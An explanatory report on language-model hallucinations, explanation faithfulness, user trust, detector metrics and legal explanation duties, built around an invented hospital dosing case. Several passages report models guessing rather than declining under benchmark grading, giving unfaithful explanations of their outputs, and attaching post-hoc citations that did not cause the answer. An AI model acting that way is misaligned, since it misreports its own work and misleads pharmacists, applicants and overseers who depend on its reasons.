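# Explainable AI for hallucination detection and user trust in high-risk deployments

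## Hallucinations, explanations and warranted trust

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output is fluent whether or not the content is correct. Researchers call a fluent statement by a model a *hallucination* if it is false or if the documents supplied to the model do not support it. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. When an organisation uses a language model for questions with serious consequences, such as a drug dose or a point of case law, someone has to decide whether to act on each answer, and an explanation is supposed to help with that decision.

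### How a model comes to write something false

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer adjusts it using the vectors of earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's *hidden states*, or activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

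Suppose the text so far ends with "the maximum dose is". The model might assign "500" a probability of 0.4 and "250" a probability of 0.3, and spread the rest over other numbers. It then draws one of them at random according to these probabilities, without looking up the correct dose, and the sentence reads equally well whichever number is drawn. The model's hidden states carry some information about which statements are unreliable, but an ordinary user sees only the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes small classifiers, called *probes*, that are trained to use the hidden states to detect invented names, dates and citations as the model writes.

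In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues examine why a model would give a wrong number a high probability. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts follow patterns that a model can learn. Others, such as a stranger's birthday, follow none, and a model can get them right only if they appear often enough in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that imitates the training text well will therefore produce some false statements where the text gives it no way to tell the two apart. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

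Later training could repair much of this by teaching models to decline, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from a guess and zero from declining, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero, and developers who choose models by these scores favour those that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.75. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only above confidence *t*. Questions about drug doses would presumably need a *t* much higher than 0.75.

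Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, list other causes, including flawed training data and the methods for picking tokens. Citing theoretical results, they add that nobody can fully eliminate hallucinations because no model can answer every possible input correctly. That inference seems too quick, since a model that lacks an answer can decline to give one, which is not a hallucination.

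### How often current models get facts wrong

Published error rates vary widely, largely because they measure different things. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model than its flagship. According to company figures reported in Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026), its error rate is 16.7%, compared with 53.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Terra. Both rates come from an internal benchmark run at low reasoning effort, a setting in which the model generates little intermediate text before it answers.

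Neither number is the chance that an ordinary ChatGPT answer contains a mistake. The 16.7% probably comes from cases that users flagged, because the only hallucination test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, uses such cases. In this type of test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI takes conversations in which users of its earlier models reported a factual error and counts how many of the new model's responses contain any error. It separately counts responses that repeat the reported error. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use.

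The comparison between models also favors newer ones, because the test uses conversations chosen because an older model failed on them. A new model with the same overall error rate but different mistakes would therefore look better than the old one. Some of the fall from 53.6% to 16.7% could come from this, but the published figures do not show how much. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained more broadly to Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

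The available figures for something closer to ordinary use are older. Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that, on prompts imitating real ChatGPT conversations, an AI grader found 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Most of that gap could arise because a response contains several claims. If a response makes seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%.

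Measured hallucination rates depend at least as much on the test as on the model. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on real traffic in 2025 with web browsing on, it found that 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses had major errors. The later GPT-5.2 comparison gave the same model a lower rate of incorrect claims (1.1%) but a higher rate of responses with major errors (7.3%). On SimpleQA, a set of hard, short factual questions, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 hallucinated on 52% of questions and answered 44% correctly. If the model declined to answer the remaining 4%, it guessed nearly every time it was unsure, much as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

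OpenAI has also published a figure for high-risk fields, but only a relative one. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims. heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* adds that the comparison is with the previous model, on critical requests in fields such as medicine, law and finance. A drop from 20% to about 10% or from 2% to about 1% would fit this figure.

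### A dose that is grounded and false

A hospital cannot infer its own error rate from any of these numbers, because its questions and documents differ from those used to produce them. In an invented example, a hospital gives its staff an assistant that uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. A doctor asks for the maximum dose of dorvacillin, a made-up antibiotic, for a patient with kidney failure. Failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so ordinary doses can build up to a toxic level. The assistant answers 500 mg every 12 hours and cites section 4 of the hospital's kidney dosing guideline. A pharmacist has to approve the order.

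Section 4 does contain that figure. The claim is therefore *grounded*, meaning that the supplied documents support it. But the hospital's copy dates from 2021, and in 2024 the manufacturer halved the limit to 250 mg after reports of seizures. The assistant's answer is grounded and false. Other answers would have combined the two properties differently:

| Answer (every 12 hours) | Guideline in the system | Grounded? | True? |
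| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 mg | 2021 edition | Yes | No |
| 250 mg | 2021 edition | No | Yes |
| 750 mg | 2021 edition | No | No |
| 250 mg | Edition with the 2024 limit | Yes | Yes |

Every row but the last counts as a hallucination under the definition above, but they need different fixes. Changing the model would not fix the first row, because the fault is in the document library. A checker that only compares answers with the 2021 guideline would pass the dangerous answer of 500 mg and flag the correct answer of 250 mg.

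Researchers and developers make similar distinctions between types of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues look for names, dates and citations that are factually false, and contrast this with earlier probes that looked for content conflicting with a source document. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists factual hallucinations and input hallucinations as distinct failures.

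### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a pharmacist asks why a model's answer is 500 mg. One reply is that section 4 of the guideline sets that limit. This is a *justification*, an argument that the claim is true. A *causal explanation* would instead identify what in the input, the training data or the model's internals produced the figure. A justification can be sound even if it played no part in producing the answer. For example, the model may have produced "500" because that number often follows the drug's name in web pages about patients with healthy kidneys, and added the citation because answers in this system usually end with one. The guideline would still support the answer, but the causal explanation would worry the pharmacist, because the number on the web and the number in the guideline may differ for the next drug.

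An experiment can help tell these apart. The hospital's engineers change the limit in the fetched passage to 300 mg and ask the same question again. If the answer changes to 300, the passage determined it, at least for this question. If the answer stays at 500, the cited passage did not determine the number. Causal explanations can also involve the model's internals. Obeso and colleagues cite research on *features*, directions in the hidden states that correspond to a recognisable concept. Some of these features track whether the model has information about a given person or thing, and they influence whether it answers or declines.

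A *faithful explanation* matches what actually drove the output. Suppose the assistant adds that it lowered the dose because of the patient's poor kidney function. This explanation is clear, mentions the right variable and would reassure most readers, but it is unfaithful if the assistant gives the same 500 mg for a patient with healthy kidneys. A faithful explanation can also be unpersuasive. For example, "the figure came from the table row for a different drug" should end anyone's confidence in the answer. The answer can also be wrong when the explanation is faithful. An explanation might accurately describe how the model copied 500 mg from the 2021 guideline, even though that is twice the safe dose for the patient.

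### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a belief, here the pharmacist's view of how likely the assistant is to be right, while *reliance* is an act, here approving the order based on the assistant's answer. A pharmacist who doubts the assistant may still approve the order at three in the morning with forty orders waiting. Another may trust it but still look up every kidney dose because hospital policy requires it.

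Trust is warranted when it matches the system's actual reliability on the kind of question at hand. Ryser and colleagues take this idea from Lee and See's model of calibrated trust, in which people can trust a system too much (overtrust) or too little (undertrust). They describe overtrust as "excessive reliance", which confuses believing that the system is reliable with acting on its answers. Separate terms for the act are clearer. *Overreliance* means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and *appropriate reliance* means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones.

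Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used language models, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These answers are stated beliefs from volunteers whom the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. For evidence of behaviour, they cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, also self-reported, in which 66% of employees relied on model outputs without checking their accuracy.

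They also review experiments in which references raised people's trust in an answer even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust typically fell once people checked the references. In the dose case, seeing "section 4" cited may therefore raise the pharmacist's trust before anyone has opened the guideline.

### Three measures for a detector

Since nobody will check every claim, a hospital may want a detector that scores each one by how likely it is to be false. For example, the detector might give two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

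**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the chance that the detector scores a random false claim above a random true one. The example contains six false–true pairs. The false claim scores higher in five of them and lower in the sixth (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. On long answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report 0.90 for their best probe, against 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

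**False positive rate** is the share of true claims that a detector wrongly flags. It depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. If the system flags everything above 0.5, it flags one of the three true claims, a rate of 33%, and catches one of the two false ones. To test the search-equipped model that labelled their training data, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The model caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. At that rate, 1,000 correct dose statements would give the pharmacist 158 false alarms.

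**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the detector assigns 100 claims a 10% chance of being false, about 10 of them should be false. If 30 are, the detector understates the risk. A detector can have a good AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a false claim would then have a stated risk of 9%.

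### What the pharmacist might ask

These terms let us separate the pharmacist's unease about the 500 mg answer into questions that need different evidence. The law may require the hospital to answer some of them.

- Does section 4 exist, and does it give this dose for this drug in kidney failure?
- Is that edition current, and do the manufacturer and other references agree with it?
- Did the number come from the guideline, or from something in the model's training data?
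- Would the answer have changed if the patient's kidneys were healthy?
- If the assistant offers its own reasons, do they match what produced the answer?
- How often is this assistant wrong about kidney doses, as opposed to questions in general?
- If the detector raised no flag, how many false claims get past it unflagged?
- Do pharmacists who see the explanation catch more wrong doses than pharmacists who see only the answer?

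## What regulators and courts require of an explanation

Several of the pharmacist's questions correspond to legal duties, but those duties don't always fall on the hospital. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. In the dose example, a software company would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. Other duties fall on lenders, bank supervisors or individual professionals, and some do not apply yet.

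### Instructions and oversight under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in products under those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. A tool sold to recommend doses for individual patients would probably be high-risk under Annex I. A general chatbot that a doctor consults probably would not, because the classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose.

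Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it creates risks, and must cover any functions that help explain its output. The dose assistant's vendor would therefore have to publish an accuracy figure, though not necessarily one for kidney doses.

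Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely automatically, and therefore too heavily, on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

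A cited passage with its edition date would help with all of this, since the pharmacist could open the guideline, see "2021" and look for something newer. A persuasive paragraph arguing for 500 mg might make it harder. Article 14 doesn't prohibit such a paragraph, but a provider that knew the paragraph led pharmacists to accept more wrong doses would struggle to present it as an oversight measure.

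None of these three articles is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Medical devices remain in the Annex I group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

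Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, contains a new Article 2(13) that also matters to the hospital. The article allows the European Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to Annex I products where the product's own safety law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, so a vendor of dosing software can't yet know how much of Articles 13 and 14 will apply to its product.

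The other provision is Article 111, a transitional rule. If a high-risk system is on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. Replacing the language model would plausibly count as such a change, but fixing a typo in the interface would not. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

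European hospitals already have a duty concerning *AI literacy*, the knowledge staff need to make informed decisions about AI. This duty applies to all deployers, whatever the risk class of their system. Deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but the omnibus softened this to taking measures to support it. One sensible measure would be to teach pharmacists that an AI system can cite a real source for a wrong dose.

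### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. In the conference slides *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, the German lawyer Stanciu (2025) describes this as the only right that the Act gives to affected people.

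Suppose a bank's model summarises loan applications and recommends decisions, and a loan officer reads a recommendation and refuses the applicant. The applicant still has a right to an explanation, even though the officer was involved. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, contrasts this right with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which is limited to solely automated decisions. A satisfactory explanation would tell the applicant what the model contributed, how much weight the officer gave it, and which facts about the application mattered most.

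The patient in the dose example would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. That right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, but not a dosing tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

It is hard to tell whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. Stanciu gave its start date as 2 August 2026, and the omnibus neither rewrote nor postponed it. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Read literally, the Act has provided this right since then.

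There are two arguments against this view. First, the Article 86 right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are mostly in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the omnibus did delay. The second argument is stronger. Article 111 exempts operators of older high-risk systems from the whole Act, apart from the prohibited practices, unless those systems have changed significantly. Operators include deployers, and every system now in use reached the market before the new cut-off of December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also treats the cut-off for existing systems as having moved to the new dates. On this reading, almost nobody can invoke Article 86 today.

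The second reading looks somewhat better. Article 111 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but different parts of that chapter start on different dates. Reed Smith's overview of the rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026 doesn't mention Article 86, and no court appears to have settled the point. A bank would lose little by preparing its explanations now, because privacy law already requires something similar for many of the same decisions.

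Article 15 of the GDPR lets people subject to automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

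That last suggestion resembles the experiment of changing the limit in the guideline and asking the model again. It explains the output by the inputs that caused it, which an organisation can do without examining the model's internals.

### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, though the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

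This is close to a legal demand for a faithful explanation. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and then drafts the letter, giving "insufficient income" as the reason. The bank's engineers find that raising the income in the application doesn't change the recommendation, but lengthening the applicant's time in her current job changes it to approval. The letter therefore gives the wrong reason, even though her income may well be low and might even justify a refusal.

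The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 applying the duty to complex algorithms. The Bureau took the view that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is opaque. The circulars only interpret the duty, which comes from the statute and Regulation B, so a lender should look to those sources whatever the circulars' current status.

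### Bank supervisors and generative models

A bank's supervisors also want evidence that its models work. The main US guidance on this used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

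Under SR 26-2, validators can assess a model's *conceptual soundness* (its design, assumptions and choice of data), compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it for deterioration. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the agencies suggest alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. A bank could therefore validate a model without any tool that examines its internal workings. The agencies accept that vendors may withhold code and data, but they still consider it sound practice to understand the design of a vendor's model and test its performance.

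SR 26-2 is of limited use for a hallucinating chatbot because a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text). The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own governance is supposed to determine the controls for them. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

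The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promises that the agencies will issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. There was no public sign of it by early December 2026. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves.

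*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that bank examiners had begun to raise AI during routine examinations. In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

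The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Citing a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even an ordinary customer service chatbot. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) says the document applies more to generative and agentic systems, which partly fills the gap left by SR 26-2.

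The OCC's supervisory framework uses explainability as one factor in rating how risky a use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision and how much it affects customers. The model's technical sophistication counts for less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

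A bank that can't explain a model's outputs would therefore presumably be asked about tighter controls rather than barred from using the model. One such control is *human-in-the-loop* review, in which a person approves each output before the bank acts on it. In a weaker version, *human-on-the-loop*, a person monitors the system and is able to intervene in practice. Neither is compulsory, since the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It also leaves their existing legal obligations unchanged, so a lender using a generative model must still give a rejected applicant specific reasons.

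The OCC seems to regard opacity as an obstacle. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an earlier OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of advanced AI. The same report also discusses the possibility of banks expanding generative AI into material financial decisions.

Canada's federal banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exemption like the one in the American footnote. Canadian banks will have to put their language models through the same cycle of risk rating, validation and monitoring as their other models. This is broader than the American requirement, but it still leaves the choice of explanation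 method largely to the bank.

### Independent review in medicine and law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails this condition isn't banned, but it falls under the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can mean a review before sale.

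The FDA's guidance on this exclusion, revised in January 2026, indicates what the basis should include. A developer can supply a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with the patient information relevant to the recommendation. None of this requires tracing a particular number through a model's layers. For the dose assistant, the text of section 4, its date and the patient's kidney function would supply much of that basis. A statement such as "The model considered the patient's overall condition" would not help, because it gives a pharmacist nothing specific to check.

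The test is weak because it concerns only whether a professional *can* review the basis. A hurried pharmacist may have every document one click away and open none of them. Software could pass by displaying its sources very well and still produce considerable overreliance.

The rules for lawyers follow a similar principle but are less detailed. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code holds solicitors accountable for work carried out through people they supervise and allows them to put only properly arguable points to a court. The code sets no standard for explaining an AI system. In practice, a solicitor needs the actual judgment behind each citation, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations.

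### Who answers for a false statement

These duties mostly apply before a hallucination causes harm. Afterwards, someone may sue. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That count starts before ChatGPT existed and is not limited to hallucinations, so it mainly shows that litigation has become common. Rulings on false statements have differed so far, partly because they apply different areas of law.

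In a case that became public in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against the company behind a chatbot. The chatbot had given him false information about a university and, when he corrected it, had offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the offer did not bind the company. It treated the chatbot as a service, for which the company was liable only if at fault, and found that the company had taken reasonable care, including by warning users about errors.

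A Georgia court reached a similar result in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court took a stricter view and issued an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had wrongly stated that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. This ruling doesn't directly contradict the other two, because an order to stop repeating a falsehood is easier to obtain than damages.

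The most instructive case for deployers is an older one from Canada. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but linked to a page that said he could not. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

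Many organisations now offer citations like the airline's link as explanations. The link gave the customer the means to discover the error, but it did not protect the airline. Warnings did help the Chinese company and OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that they would protect a hospital. A pharmacist consults the dose assistant because the hospital has supplied it for that purpose, and the hospital owes its patients a far stricter duty than a chatbot company owes a curious user.

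### Whether any rule reaches the model's internals

None of these rules routinely requires a deployer to explain a claim in terms of hidden states or features. A deployer can meet most of them by providing grounds that a competent person can review and assigning someone with the time and authority to disagree. The credit and privacy rules also require the reasons given to match what drove the decision, but experiments that change the inputs could supply the evidence for this. Examining the model's internals might reveal a cause that those experiments missed, but the law lets the organisation decide whether to do so.

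The power that comes closest to an exception belongs to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. Under the omnibus, it can order the operators it directly supervises to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". That wording is broad enough to cover the systems' internals, though the explanation would go to an investigator, not a pharmacist or patient.

| Duty | Who must act | Explanation needed | Date |
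| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Enough for a trained person to interpret and override the output | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 if read literally; probably later in practice |
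| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation responsible for the data | Procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| US Regulation B | Lender | Specific reasons that match the factors used | In force |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly large US banks | Evidence of soundness; generative AI excluded | 17 April 2026, not enforceable |
| OCC framework | Bank examiners | None fixed; explainability affects the risk rating | 4 November 2026, no new requirements for banks |
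| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Canadian financial institutions | Validation and monitoring in proportion to risk | 1 May 2027 |
| US device exclusion | Software developer | A basis that a health professional can review independently | In force |
| Solicitors' code | Solicitor | None fixed; the solicitor needs the sources to check the work | In force |

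## Tracing a claim to the documents behind it

The easiest way to show where a claim came from is to cite a document. A pharmacist who opens the cited section can confirm that it supports a 500 mg dose, but not that the model took the number from it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it.

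### How citations get into an answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to attach citations. In the simplest, the model answers from memory, and software then searches for documents that agree with the answer. In another, the model reads retrieved documents before answering, but a separate search adds the citations afterwards. Neither kind of citation can show where the answer came from, because the software chooses it after the answer is written. In many RAG systems, the model writes the citations as it writes the answer. These citations may reflect the documents the model used, but they are not guaranteed to.

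Anthropic's *Citations* documents a commercial version for its Claude models. The service splits each document into sentences, and the model marks which ones support each claim. Software then turns the marks into quoted text with a location, such as a page number for a PDF. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that these pointers would be valid. A valid pointer leads to a passage that exists in the document, but that passage may not support the claim.

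The service can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, so it couldn't cite a photographed dosing table. The model can't cite a document's title either, but the service returns the title with each citation, so the hospital could put "2021 edition" in the title and display it next to the dose.

### Real quotes that don't support the whole claim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested citations on material close to the dose case. They gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They asked the models 222 synthetic questions and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quote was real, and another language model judged whether the quotes alone established the whole claim.

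Claude Opus 5 attached a real quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. The rate of full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5-mini, the best model. When a quote fell short, it usually left out a detail of the claim. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks, but its quote confirmed only the dose and not the starting week.

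Most of the unsupported claims seem to be poorly quoted rather than invented. When a language model searched the same guideline sections for better evidence, the supported share of Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%. Still, if a quote gave dorvacillin's dose but omitted "in kidney failure", the pharmacist could not use it to confirm that the dose applies to patients with kidney failure.

### Citations added after the fact

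Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees. The resulting text can be identical to that of a faithful citation, so telling the two apart takes an experiment.

Researchers tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for RAG, which answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited them. They then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. A model that cites passages for their meaning should rarely cite the altered one. In the cases where Command R+ repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was random, and 57% of the time when it was one the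 model had identified as relevant but not cited.

The paper's abstract presents this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The figure comes from a test designed to provoke unfaithful citations, so it is misleading as a general rate.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They copied four words of each claim into a fetched passage that the model had not cited for that claim. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After they added four words of that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

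These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models and different rules for choosing the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, including those where the model didn't repeat the phrase. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. The altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model instructed to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following those instructions. They did not check by hand how often this happened. The test therefore shows how easily a citation moves, but does not establish that the original answer came from memory.

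They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web text. This is not very surprising, since the reward never depended on the citations. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points.

### Changing the number in the documents

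Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where a claim comes from. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, often a year, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. This is similar to changing the guideline's limit to 300 mg and asking again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

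Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this measure. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. The automated support checker tested in the study could not separate the two groups, apparently in part because it did not detect that the edited passage gave a different number.

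The rates depend heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so 4.6% is probably the fairest of the three figures.

Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. It is unclear from this whether the trend continues in the much larger commercial models that a hospital would buy. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer that reported both the planted number and the one it recalled, and warned that the source looked wrong. A pharmacist would want that warning when the source is an outdated guideline.

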